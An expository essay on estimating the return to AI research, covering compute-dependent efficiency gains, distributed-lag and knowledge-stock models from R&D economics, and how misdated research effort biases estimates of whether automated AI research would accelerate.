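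Scale dependence also can't explain all recent progress. Anson Ho observed in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### Davidson's case for a small correction

If growth in compute inflates measured efficiency growth, estimates of the return to research, r, will be too high for a world in which AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson accepts this but argues that the error is probably small, because AI companies compare each model with a recent predecessor rather than a much older design.

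In another of his invented examples, a company trains a model on 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It estimates from its scaling curve that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so efficiency has risen about 3.3-fold. If both models use mixture-of-experts layers, those layers cancel out even if they save more compute at the larger scale, so the extra compute can raise the measured gain only through methods new in 2026.

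To remove that remaining bias, Davidson would train the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25 operations. If the older methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, the true gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. Because r depends on growth rates, which are logarithms of these factors, the correction lowers r by 24%, enough to turn an estimate of 1.3 into 0.99, just below the threshold for acceleration (own calculation). The numbers are invented, so they don't show how large the real correction would be.

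The transformer gives a rough upper range for a single method, since few innovations depend so strongly on scale. If compute triples each year, the gain from a method with the transformer's exponent grows by 11% in three months, by 53% in a year and almost 13-fold in six years (own calculation). Frequent comparisons therefore remove most of the inflation, provided the company measures a method soon after finding it. If the company measures the saving only in a large training run a year later, the estimate includes a full year of compute growth, even if the company compares models every month.

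Davidson's correction also leaves out how compute affects which methods researchers can find. Forethought describes new sets of ideas becoming worth exploring as training runs grow. If compute were frozen, researchers would exhaust the current set, and progress might slow more than any comparison of past models implies. Josephson makes a related argument, based on a literature review and tests on a model with 165 million parameters. Methods that worked at any scale cut compute needs by a combined factor of 3.5, while the transformer and its relatives cut them by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson thinks the transformer and its relatives also needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

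Davidson had objected to this earlier, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress had not slowed as fewer companies could afford frontier runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. That reply partly supports Davidson, because a company with a fixed but very large stock of chips could keep running such experiments. Forethought adds that more gains might be available at some future scale than at any so far, so scale dependence could make an acceleration more likely if it began after compute had grown further.

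### How companies measure progress

Davidson calls his account of company practice a guess, and public evidence only partly supports it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal record of perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. That is roughly one every four months (own calculation). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic and wrote that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

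So both companies track a consistent measure from model to model. But a falling loss curve reflects both better methods and more compute, and it doesn't show how much compute the previous methods would have needed. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei as saying that companies regularly find savings of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. His remark comes closer to the calculation Davidson describes and suggests that companies estimate savings method by method, but he didn't say at what scale or against which baseline.

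Companies may also go much longer than a few months between large increases in pretraining compute. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research in larger runs during 2026. The user considers this the default explanation for a sudden fall in OpenAI's loss but doesn't claim to know that it is true. If it is, comparing base models from before and after the gap would capture both two years of new methods and a large jump in compute, and Davidson's correction would be much larger than in his example.

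### Measurements that would settle the size of the bias

The most useful data would compare two successive sets of methods at both the old and the new frontier of compute. If the new methods save the same factor of compute at both levels, growth in compute has not inflated the estimate. A company may already have most of the necessary results. If it tested the new methods at 3 × 10^24 operations before a run of 3 × 10^25, researchers can interpolate the methods' performance at the previous year's frontier of 10^25 instead of paying for another large run. To calculate r, they would also need the growth in research effort over the same period.

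Companies would also need to repeat the comparison on benchmarks after post-training, because loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity still improve about half as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too, since a small model rarely succeeds at hard tasks and so has few successes to learn from, but nobody has published a curve showing how its compute savings change as compute grows.

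To test whether freezing compute would also cut off the supply of new methods, the company could report, for each method in a new model, the smallest training run in which it clearly beat the method it replaced. If most of the methods showed an advantage in runs well below the previous year's frontier, researchers could have found them without larger runs. If many showed an advantage only above that frontier, even a correctly measured past value of r would be too high for a period of constant compute.

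## Models that spread the effect of research over time

A company's research in a single month reaches its models at many different dates, and a single fixed delay, as in I(t − L), can't represent this spread. Economists instead use a distributed-lag model, a regression in which output depends on inputs from many past periods, each with its own weight:

y_t = a + w_0 I_t + w_1 I_(t−1) + … + w_n I_(t−n) + e_t

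Here y_t is output in period t, I_(t−k) is research effort k periods earlier, a is a constant, and e_t covers everything the model leaves out.

### Short-run effect, long-run effect and mean lag

The weight w_0 is the short-run effect, the rise in this year's output from one more unit of effort this year. The sum of all the weights is the long-run effect, the eventual rise in yearly output if effort stays one unit higher for good. Dividing each weight by that sum gives the lag distribution, and the mean lag is the average delay:

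mean lag = (0 × w_0 + 1 × w_1 + … + n × w_n) / (w_0 + w_1 + … + w_n)

With weights of 0, 1, 2 and 1, the short-run effect is zero, the long-run effect is 4 and the mean lag is two years. The formula makes sense only if all the weights have the same sign; weights of 3 and −2, for example, would give a mean lag of minus two years.

The weights also depend on whether y is a growth rate or a level. In the law of progress, effort raises the growth rate of efficiency, and the resulting gain is permanent. If the weights are 0, 1, 2 and 1 in an equation for yearly gains, they are 0, 1, 3 and 4 in an equation for the level, and stay at 4 in every later year. Most studies of productivity explain the level and let the weights fall back toward zero as new products replace old ones. Their mean lags therefore include both the wait for a benefit and the time it lasts, and are much longer than the wait alone.

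### Choosing a shape for the weights

Estimating every weight separately from the data means estimating n + 1 weights, and research budgets usually change too smoothly to do this reliably. Analysts commonly assume instead that the weights follow a curve that depends on a few numbers. In the table, b sets the size of the total effect.

| Model | Weight at lag k | Shape | Numbers to estimate | Typical failure |
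|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free weights | w_k | Any | n + 1 | Weights jump up and down, and some are negative |
| Geometric (Koyck) | b(1 − φ)φ^k | Highest at once, then falls by a constant percentage | 2 | Leaves no time for development or adoption |
| Polynomial (Almon) | a_0 + a_1 k + a_2 k², up to lag n | Smooth curve, often a hump | 3, after choosing n | Can turn negative near the ends, and changes with n |
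| Gamma | b(k + 1)^p q^k | Hump with a long tail | 3 | Very different values of p and q can fit about equally well |
| Trapezoid | Straight lines up, across and down | Flat-topped hump | 1, after choosing the corners | The chosen corners settle most of the answer |
| Knowledge stock with start-up delay g | b(1 − δ)^(k−g) from lag g on, zero before | Nothing, then a sudden peak and decay | 3, though analysts often assume g and δ | The whole gain arrives on one date |

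The geometric model owes its popularity to a shortcut that the Dutch economist Leendert Koyck published in 1954. It replaces an endless list of weights with two coefficients:

1. Without the constant and the error, the model is y_t = b(1 − φ)(I_t + φ I_(t−1) + φ² I_(t−2) + …).
2. Last year's equation, multiplied by φ, contains every term of that sum except the first. Subtracting it leaves y_t = φ y_(t−1) + b(1 − φ) I_t.

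An analyst then needs only this year's effort and last year's output. But output can resemble last year's for reasons unrelated to research, such as a slow change in demand. In that case the estimate of φ is too high and the lag looks longer than it is.

Shirley Almon's polynomial model allows a delayed peak. With a quadratic curve and lags of up to ten years, three numbers determine all eleven weights. The curve can fall below zero, though, so research from nine or ten years ago can seem to reduce output. The gamma curve and the trapezoid avoid negative weights. A gamma curve with p = 0 is the geometric model, and a larger p moves the peak later.

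### Knowledge stocks

A knowledge stock is a weighted sum of past research effort, which analysts use in place of current effort. The standard version works like a warehouse in which new research arrives after a delay and some of the contents spoil each year:

K_t = (1 − δ) K_(t−1) + I_(t−g)

The start-up delay, g, is the time before research has any effect, and δ is the share of the stock that becomes obsolete each year. The mean lag is g + (1 − δ)/δ, which is 7.7 years when g is two years and δ is 15% (own calculation). Analysts usually assume that productivity is proportional to K^ε, where ε is the elasticity of productivity with respect to knowledge.

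Most studies of industrial research leave out the delay before it takes effect. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) cites a review of 128 studies with 1,464 estimates of the return to industrial research. Of these estimates, 88.2% allowed no start-up delay, and 64.4% assumed depreciation of exactly 15% a year. *Slow Magic* (Alston, Pardey and two colleagues, 2023) argues more broadly that research takes many years to affect productivity and then affects it for a long time, and that "many economists get this wrong".

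Depreciation suits knowledge that loses value over time. A wheat variety loses its resistance as pests evolve, and a drug loses sales when a better one appears. But a method that halves the compute needed to reach GPT-2's loss will still halve it in ten years. A knowledge stock with 15% depreciation would imply that algorithmic efficiency falls if research stops, which makes little sense for A as the law of progress defines it. For AI, δ should therefore be close to zero in an equation for the level of efficiency, and the delay and the gradual rise matter more.

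### Two models of the same jump in effort

Suppose a company's research effort has been 100 units a year for a long time, then jumps to 200 in year 0 and stays there. The table compares a geometric model with φ = 0.75 and a trapezoid that rises in year 1, is flat from year 2 to year 4 and ends after year 5. In both, the weights add up to 100% and the mean lag is three years. The stock is the weighted sum of current and past effort (own calculation).

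| Year | Effort | Geometric weight at this lag | Geometric stock | Trapezoid weight at this lag | Trapezoid stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 25.0% | 125.0 | 0% | 100.0 |
| 1 | 200 | 18.8% | 143.8 | 12.5% | 112.5 |
| 2 | 200 | 14.1% | 157.8 | 25.0% | 137.5 |
| 3 | 200 | 10.5% | 168.4 | 25.0% | 162.5 |
| 4 | 200 | 7.9% | 176.3 | 25.0% | 187.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 5.9% | 182.2 | 12.5% | 200.0 |
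| 6 | 200 | 4.4% | 186.7 | 0% | 200.0 |

After one year, 44% of the increase has arrived in the geometric model and only 12.5% in the trapezoid model. By year 5, the trapezoid model has overtaken the geometric one. Two companies with the same mean lag could therefore show very different progress a year after a hiring surge.

### Lags in industrial research

Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, explains why research in ordinary companies takes time to have an effect. A project can take more than a year, managers need time to decide whether to use the result, and customers need time to hear about a new product. A large company has many projects at different stages, so the combined effect of its research over time follows a rather flat, bell-shaped curve. Griliches expected the effect of commercial research on a company's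 own earnings to peak after three to five years, with little left after ten.

The direct evidence suggests a shorter wait. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, used two older surveys to estimate that research spending starts to bring in income after 1.2 to 2.5 years on average. In electronics, firms spent the average research dollar ten months before a project ended and began selling the product four months after it ended. Makers of durable goods took about a year and a half to start selling a finished design.

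These lags are much shorter than the time from idea to product, because companies spend most of a project's budget near its end. Likewise, if most AI research compute goes into the last and largest tests of a method, the average unit of effort has a shorter production lag than the original idea.

Pakes and Schankerman also estimated depreciation, using patent renewals in the 1930s. In the countries they studied, owners had to pay an annual fee to keep a patent, and the fee rose as the patent aged. A sensible owner stops paying once the patent earns less than the fee. By comparing renewals in four countries where fees rose at different speeds, they found that the income from a patent fell by about 25% a year (95% interval: 18% to 36%). This rate measures the owner's loss of income. It is too high for an industry's total knowledge, because an idea still works after rivals copy it, even though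 its inventor earns less from it.

Patent data can be used to estimate the weight of each year's research spending without assuming a pattern in advance. Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1984), in *Is There a Lag?*, compared research spending with patent applications at 642 American manufacturers during the 1970s. Most of the measurable effect came in the same year. A 1% rise in current spending was associated with about 0.3% more applications, and the few earlier years they could observe added only about 0.05%. Spending from before the data began seemed to add perhaps another 0.25%, but they could only infer that part.

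Even a correct estimate of the lag between research and patents would understate the lag between research and productivity gains. Companies often apply for a patent before they pay for most of the development, so the application comes well before the product. Similarly, an AI company's internal test result may follow the research within weeks, but it comes before the training run that uses the method.

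Academic research takes years to reach the market. *Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991) surveyed 76 large American companies about products and processes that, without recent academic research, they would have developed much later or not at all. The average time from the academic finding to the first sale or use was about seven years for these innovations, and 6.4 years for those that academic research had helped but not made possible.

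Mansfield counted only research less than 15 years old, so his survey excluded the longest lags. When an innovation needed several findings, he measured the lag from the last one, which shortens it further. An earlier study without the 15-year limit found a similar average of 7.2 years, but it covered different innovations. All these lags are measured only to the first commercial use, when most of the effect on productivity is still to come. In 1990, the economist James Adams estimated that academic science took roughly 20 years to affect productivity in manufacturing.

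### Decades-long lags in agriculture

Economists have better data on farm research than on almost any other kind, and they find the longest lags there. Alston and Pardey report that two models dominate the field, a 35-year trapezoid from Wallace Huffman and Robert Evenson and a 50-year gamma curve that Alston helped to develop. Both begin with a period of no effect and describe the average of many innovations, some of which reach farms much sooner than others. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's agriculture college, the economist Chavas and a colleague found that private farm research has its peak effect after five to ten years, while public research has its major effect after 15 to 25.

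Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, compared the main models on long-run data for US agriculture and preferred a 50-year gamma curve. They estimated that 1% more knowledge raises farm productivity by 0.21%. An earlier version by Wang and colleagues gave 0.28%, and Alston and Pardey's 2022 summary of the work gave 0.31%. The estimate fell by about a third across these versions, although the team preferred the same family of curves throughout.

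A fifty-year lag is less implausible for software than it sounds, because most of it isn't a delay. The preferred gamma curve of 2022 has p = 3 and q = 0.8. If it starts without a further delay, its weights peak after about 12 years and its mean lag is 17 years. Counting only the rise to the peak, the benefit takes about six years to arrive on average (own calculation). The remaining years are the time farmers keep benefiting before something better replaces the innovation. Six years is close to Mansfield's seven and to the 6.5 years that the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers suggested as a middle estimate for all research.

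Farm research also has delays that AI research doesn't. A breeder has to wait for plants to grow, and seed companies have to multiply a new variety before they can sell it. These studies are useful to an AI forecaster mainly for their methods and the shape of the curve, but the length of the lag has to be estimated from data on AI.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The timing of research is part of a dispute about a well-known finding in the economics of innovation, that research productivity has fallen. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by the number of researchers. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of male college graduates. In the US economy as a whole, the number of researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the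 2000s while growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell 41-fold. The paper finds the same pattern in computer chips, where maintaining the usual rate of progress took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

Bloom and colleagues compare growth in the whole economy in each decade with research in the same decade. For crops, they compare research in one year with growth in yields per acre over the next five years. In their model, research takes effect almost immediately, and the effect never fades.

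Alston and Pardey reject both assumptions. New crops and machines take years or decades to develop and spread, so today's farm research has little effect on today's growth. Innovations also go out of use. In a model where the stock of knowledge depreciates, a constant research budget eventually only replaces what becomes obsolete, and productivity stops growing. Growth per researcher falls to zero, although each dollar of research adds as much to the stock as before. Bloom and colleagues' definition would count this as ideas becoming harder to find.

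#### The negative coefficient

Alston and Pardey test the timing assumption using farm regressions they ran with Wang. One regression treats the effect of research as immediate and permanent, as Bloom and colleagues do. Its estimated elasticity is −0.115, which implies that research reduces productivity. Alston and Pardey call this estimate statistically significant, but it is only 1.9 times its standard error, slightly below the usual threshold, and their table doesn't mark it as significant.

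The negative sign is also weaker evidence than it appears. The regression assumes that research productivity is constant, which is the hypothesis Bloom and colleagues wanted to reject. If research productivity fell, this assumption could easily produce a negative coefficient. The regression also includes a time trend, which absorbs most of the steady growth, so the coefficient depends on departures from the trend. Farm productivity growth slowed while research accumulated, and that alone could make the sign negative. The result is evidence against the combination of immediate effects and constant research productivity, but it doesn't show which of the two assumptions is wrong.

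#### New varieties of wheat

In the original study, Bloom and colleagues found that research on wheat seed rose 6.1-fold from 1969 to 2009, while growth in yield (harvest per acre) per unit of research fell 11.7-fold. Alston and Pardey instead counted the new wheat varieties that farmers planted. Farmers began planting about four a year in the 1920s, 20 to 30 a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The number of wheat breeders stayed near 200 from 1970 on.

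Alston and Pardey prefer to divide the number of new varieties by a knowledge stock, which they built with a gamma curve, because a new variety comes from years of earlier work. The stock grew from $22 million in 1970 to $106 million in 2017, much faster than the number of breeders, so using it makes it harder to show that breeders stayed productive. New varieties per dollar of stock fell until the early 1990s, then leveled off, and rose after about 2000. Alston and Pardey conclude that breeders have not become less productive in recent decades.

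Some crop varieties represent more progress than others. If each new variety improves the harvest less than earlier ones did, breeders can release more varieties while yields grow more slowly in percentage terms, as they have. Yields are also an imperfect measure. Breeders have to replace varieties as the climate and pests change, and this work prevents losses without raising the harvest, so neither yields nor the number of varieties can separate new progress from maintenance.

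#### The case for Bloom and colleagues

A delay of fixed length can't explain a long decline in research productivity if effort grew steadily. If effort grows 4.3% a year, the average in Bloom and colleagues' data, effort 20 years earlier is always 43% of current effort. Using the earlier figure would make research productivity 2.3 times as high in every year, but it would fall just as fast (own calculation).

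How Alston and Pardey connect knowledge to growth matters more to their argument. In their model with an elasticity of 0.3, if research grows 4.3% a year forever, the knowledge stock also grows 4.3% a year and productivity grows 1.3%. Productivity growth per researcher then falls by 4.1% a year, even though the research process never changes (own calculation). The two sides would agree on all of these numbers but disagree about what to call the decline. Bloom and colleagues write that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?", and Alston and Pardey reply that they would have had much less quarrel with that paper.

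Alston and Pardey also object that Bloom and colleagues' spending series measures a stock of research capital instead of yearly effort, but the series measures gross investment, which is a yearly flow. With their own series, Alston and Pardey find a 38-fold fall in the same ratio, almost the same as Bloom and colleagues' result.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses census records on American firms to study separately how research relates to patents and how patents relate to growth. Patents per research dollar rose from 1977 to 2017. At the start of that period, 1% more research spending went with 0.26% more patents at a firm, and by the end it went with 0.48% more. Firms with faster patent growth still had faster growth in sales per worker, but other factors increasingly held growth down. These results support Alston and Pardey's view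 that slow growth doesn't prove a shortage of ideas. However, patents cover only some ideas, and a company's reasons for patenting can change over 40 years.

For AI, the question is closer to the one Bloom and colleagues asked. The law of progress measures how much research effort another percentage gain in efficiency takes, so a hundred new methods that together save 2% of compute count as little progress. The farm data still give a reason to build delays into that law, because a fixed delay is harmless when research effort grows steadily, but AI automation may change that effort suddenly.

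### Why smooth growth hides the weights

Suppose effort doubles every year. Last year's effort is then always half of this year's, so with two weights the model becomes

w_0 I_t + w_1 I_(t−1) = (w_0 + w_1/2) I_t

Weights of 1 and 0 fit exactly as well as weights of 0 and 2, or 3 and −4. The long-run effect is 1 in the first pair, 2 in the next and −1 in the last. No amount of such data can tell an analyst which is right. More generally, if effort grows by a factor G each year, the knowledge stock is

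K_t = I_t × (w_0 + w_1/G + w_2/G² + …)

The sum in brackets is constant, so the stock grows at the same rate as effort whatever the weights. If effort grew 40% a year, the geometric stock from the earlier example would always equal 54% of current effort, and the trapezoid stock 40% (own calculation). A regression on logarithms would absorb this difference in its constant term and fit equally well with either stock.

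Real budgets don't grow quite so smoothly, but the irregularities are often too small to separate the effect of one year's spending from another's. Hall and colleagues used data from 346 firms to estimate eight free weights relating patents to research spending in the current year and the seven years before it. The weights were, in that order, 0.34, −0.30, 0.09, 0.02, 0.24, −0.01, 0.10 and 0.10. Each had a standard error between 0.12 and 0.23, so none was clearly different from zero. Their sum, 0.57, was much more precise, with a standard error of 0.07. The data showed that higher research spending went with more patents, but showed almost nothing about the length of the lag.

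The long farm series has the same problem. Alston and Pardey report sums of squared errors (lower is better) of 0.073 for the trapezoid, 0.074 for the preferred gamma curve, and 0.078 for a geometric model with 15% depreciation, although the geometric model's mean lag is under six years instead of 17. The elasticity is 0.31 with the gamma curve and 0.21 with the geometric model. The gamma curve does better in further tests for trending data, which the trapezoid fails despite having the best fit. Alston and Pardey acknowledge that the choice of model rests on knowledge of how farm research works, because the statistics alone are less conclusive.

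Griliches had recommended in 1979 that economists take the shape of the lags from prior knowledge and accept "a moderation of our demands on the data", because research spending in one year is so similar to spending in the next. He also suggested using data on individual firms, whose budgets vary more than an industry's, but data on one firm leave out the benefits its research brings to others. The later patent study shows that even hundreds of firms may not be enough when each firm's budget changes little from year to year.

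AI data are much scarcer. An analyst who used quarterly data and allowed delays of up to three years would have to estimate 13 weights, as many as there are models in OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, in addition to λ and β. AI research effort has also grown quickly and fairly steadily, which is the worst case for estimating the weights. Sudden changes, such as a large new cluster, a pause in training or a merger, would help most, especially if they happened at different companies on different dates.

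### A prior from dated AI methods

A Bayesian analysis puts Griliches's advice into numbers. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability for each possible lag based on outside evidence, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable the observed data would be if that lag were correct. The result, rescaled to add up to 100%, is the posterior. The nine methods dated earlier, with lags of 0 to 59 months from paper to large model, can supply a prior (own calculation throughout):

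1. Suppose that counting from the research to internal use, instead of from the paper to the release, adds six months to each lag. The nine lags then run from 6 to 65 months.
2. A lognormal curve, a skewed hump that never goes below zero, summarizes them. Its median is about 15 months, and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.78.
3. The curve gives the weights. About 13% of the effect arrives within six months, 27% in the next six, 34% in the second year, 14% in the third and 12% later.
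4. Nine successful methods are a small and biased sample, so the median itself needs a wide range. A standard deviation of 0.5 in its logarithm gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 39 months.

The weights then replace current effort in the law of progress:

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) (p_0 I_t + p_1 I_(t−1) + p_2 I_(t−2) + …)^λ

where the p's are the shares from the third step and add up to 1. The analyst estimates θ, β, λ and the median lag together, so that uncertainty about the timing carries over into the uncertainty about the return to research. The weights belong to yearly gains and need no depreciation, since a gain in efficiency stays.

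An example with only three possible medians, 7, 15 and 30 months, shows how the data change the prior. The prior above gives them probabilities of 20%, 59% and 21%. If effort has grown smoothly, all three fit about equally well, and the posterior is almost identical to the prior. If a company instead suddenly doubled its research and its efficiency responded slowly, the data might be twice as probable with a 15-month median as with a 7-month median, and ten times as probable with a 30-month median as with a 7-month median. The posterior would then be 6%, 34% and 60%.

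The six-month correction in the first step is a guess, so an analyst should repeat the fit with a different prior, such as one with a median of 30 months. If the estimated lag follows the prior each time, the data contain no information about timing. Any conclusion that changes with the prior depends on the adoption dates alone.

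## How wrong timing distorts the estimated return

An analyst who ignores the delay between research and efficiency gains pairs each gain with research effort from the wrong date. The estimated return to research, r, is still correct if effort grew at a steady rate in between, but it can be wrong by a factor of four if that rate changed. Much of that error would occur even if research took effect at once, because efficiency takes years to settle into a new rate of growth.

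Assuming a single fixed lag is enough to derive these errors. The examples use log points, or changes in the natural logarithm, because percentages exaggerate fast growth. Growth of 0.86 log points a year multiplies effort by e^0.86, or 2.36, while growth of 0.20 log points multiplies it by 1.22.

### Steady growth

Suppose research takes effect after L years, so that the law of progress becomes

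(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) I(t − L)^λ

If effort grows at a constant rate g, the effect of the lag follows in two steps:

1. Effort L years ago was smaller than current effort by a constant factor: I(t − L) = I(t) e^(−gL).
2. Substituting this into the law gives (dA/dt)/A = [θ e^(−λgL)] A^(−β) I(t)^λ.

The result is the ordinary law with a smaller constant. An analyst who uses current effort will estimate θ at e^(−λgL) times its true value, but will still estimate r correctly, because the ratio of the two growth rates is still λ/β. In the earlier example, a method took 17 months to get from research to a benchmark score, and effort doubled every year. If λ is 1, the analyst's θ is 37% of the true value (own calculation). A spread of lags also leaves r unchanged.

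The error in θ matters when someone uses the fitted law to forecast the effect of a change in effort. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, the lag is one year, and effort stops growing after a long period of growth at 0.86 log points a year. The fitted law predicts that progress slows immediately and that efficiency doubles over the next year. But the past year's research has yet to take effect, so efficiency keeps growing at the old rate for another year, by a factor of 2.36. In the long run, the forecast is too low by the same factor, even though r is exactly right (own calculation).

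### Why past data show only the total lag

An outside analyst also sees efficiency late. Let B(t) be the efficiency in the analyst's data at time t, which is the developer's actual efficiency M years earlier, so B(t) = A(t − M). Then:

1. The growth rate of B at time t equals the growth rate of A at time t − M.
2. By the law with a production lag, that growth rate is θ A(t − M)^(−β) I(t − M − L)^λ.
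3. Since A(t − M) is B(t), the growth rate of B is θ B(t)^(−β) I(t − (L + M))^λ.

The production lag L and the measurement lag M affect the measured series only through their sum, L + M. A production lag of 12 months and a measurement lag of 5 months produce the same series as lags of 5 and 12 months, or 17 and 0. To separate the lags, the analyst needs another kind of evidence, such as the date when a developer's staff began using a model, because more data of the same kind or a better regression would not help.

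The proof assumes that the difficulty of further progress depends on efficiency when a gain arrives, but it might instead depend on efficiency when the researchers did their work. The growth of B would then depend on B(t − L) as well as on I(t − (L + M)), and a long record with sudden changes could in principle distinguish L from M. A record of steady growth still couldn't, because B(t − L) would always be the same fraction of B(t).

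### When the growth of effort changes

Suppose the true return, r, is 1 and research effort has long grown by 0.20 log points a year, so efficiency has too. Effort growth then jumps to 0.86, the rate that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses for research staff at leading AI companies since late 2022. With a one-year lag, efficiency keeps growing at 0.20 for another year. An analyst who divides efficiency growth by effort growth during that year estimates r as 0.20/0.86, or 0.23.

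If effort growth instead falls from 0.86 to 0.20, the ratio in the following year is 4.3. Researchers are exactly as productive in both cases. During the first L years after a change, the ratio equals

r × (old growth rate of effort) / (new growth rate of effort)

So dividing current growth rates understates r after effort growth has risen and overstates it after effort growth has fallen.

Cunningham and colleagues note that the ratio is exact only when efficiency grows at a constant rate, and approximately right when that rate is roughly constant. They consider the smooth record of algorithmic progress a reason to use it. With a lag, however, the ratio can be wrong even when growth is smooth. In the year after the jump, efficiency grows at a constant rate, but the ratio is too low by a factor of 4.3.

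Tadepalli sets a stricter condition, that effort and efficiency must both grow at constant rates over the period studied. A period of nine months after the jump would meet even that condition, so the analyst also has to check that effort grew at the same rate for at least L + M years before the period began.

### Slow adjustment without a lag

Now suppose research takes effect immediately. Write x for the growth rate of efficiency and g for the growth rate of effort. Taking logarithms of the law gives

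ln x = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

The derivative of ln A is x and the derivative of ln I is g, so differentiating and multiplying by x gives

dx/dt = x(λg − βx)

Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues both derive a version of this equation, then set the left side to zero to get the ratio formula. Before the jump in effort growth, λg and βx are equal. The jump raises λg at once, but x can rise only gradually, because it depends on the level of effort, which takes time to build up. Meanwhile, faster progress makes further progress harder more quickly. The growth rate of efficiency stops rising when it reaches rg. If x₀ is its value at the jump, the ratio after t years is

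x/g = r / (1 + c e^(−λgt)), where c = rg/x₀ − 1

With λ = β = 0.5 and effort growth that jumps from 0.20 to 0.86, c is 3.3. The table shows the ratio an analyst would calculate each year (own calculation). The true r is 1 throughout.

| Years after the jump | Efficiency growth, no lag | Ratio, no lag | Ratio, one-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
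| 3 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

After two years, the ratio is 0.42 without a lag and 0.32 with one. Slow adjustment accounts for 0.58 of the total error of 0.68, and the lag for only 0.10. Even without a lag, the ratio takes almost eight years to come within 10% of the true value. A low ratio soon after a hiring boom is therefore weak evidence of either a low return or a long lag.

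Most analysts compare efficiency at two dates, which measures average growth between them. This average includes the slow early months, so the error is larger than it would be using the growth rate on the last day. Over the first two years after the jump, the ratio of average efficiency growth to effort growth is 0.32 without a lag and 0.25 with one (own calculation).

When λ is larger, adjustment is faster and the lag accounts for more of the error. If λ and β are both 1, the ratio after two years is 0.63 without a lag and 0.42 with one (own calculation). Erdil and colleagues prove that, in a model without a lag, the ratio approaches the true r as λ becomes very large, provided effort rises continuously. But Tadepalli's model, like many others, limits λ to at most 1. Within that range, slow adjustment causes more of the error than the lag does in this example.

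Wrong timing can also make the estimated return too high, which may be why dividing Stockfish's growth rates gave almost three times the fitted r of 0.83. Erdil and colleagues' fitted λ is 0.39 and the number of tests grew 23% a year, so the adjustment rate λg is about 0.09 a year. The adjustment time, 1/(λg), is about eleven years, roughly as long as the whole record. At the fitted return, steady growth in efficiency would be about 19% a year, but Stockfish improved by 55% a year (own calculation). On this reading, Stockfish was still in an early period of fast progress, so dividing the growth rates overstated the return.

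An analyst who knows λ can correct for slow adjustment by rearranging the equation for dx/dt:

r = λx / (λg − (dx/dt)/x)

Two years after the jump, with no lag, efficiency grows by 0.36 a year, and that rate is rising by 25% a year. The formula gives 0.18/(0.43 − 0.25) = 1. It also works at that date if there is a one-year lag the analyst doesn't know about, because effort growth has been constant for more than a year. An unknown lag of L years makes this estimate wrong only during the first L years after effort growth changes.

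### Regressions on effort alone

Some analysts remove the steady trends and study the remaining fluctuations, hoping to learn the effect of research effort from years when it was unusually high. This avoids the problem that everything grows together, but it makes the result much more sensitive to dating errors.

Let i_t be the deviation of log effort from its trend in year t, and y_t the deviation of the logarithm of efficiency's growth rate. Leave out the difficulty term for now, and suppose the true relationship has a lag of k years:

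y_t = λ i_(t−k) + e_t

where e_t is unrelated to effort. The analyst regresses y_t on i_t, the effort of the same year:

1. In a large sample, the estimated coefficient is the covariance of y_t and i_t, divided by the variance of i_t.
2. Since e_t is unrelated to effort, that covariance is λ times the covariance of i_(t−k) and i_t.
3. Dividing by the variance gives λρ_k, where ρ_k is the autocorrelation of effort at k years, meaning the correlation between its deviations k years apart.

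If the autocorrelation is 0.6 at one year and 0.36 at two, a true λ of 0.5 is estimated as 0.30 when the analyst misses a one-year lag and as 0.18 when the analyst misses a two-year lag (own calculation). Assuming too long a lag shrinks the estimate by the same amount, because the autocorrelation ρ_k depends only on the size of the timing error, k. An analyst who assumes a three-year lag when the true lag is one year also gets 0.18.

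Misdating can even reverse the sign of the estimated return. If a company expands in bursts, a year of unusually high effort may come two years after one of unusually low effort. Then ρ_2 is negative, and effort appears to slow progress. Short records make this more likely. With the usual sample formula, the autocorrelations of a series measured around its own fitted trend sum to −0.5 over all positive lags, so some must be negative.

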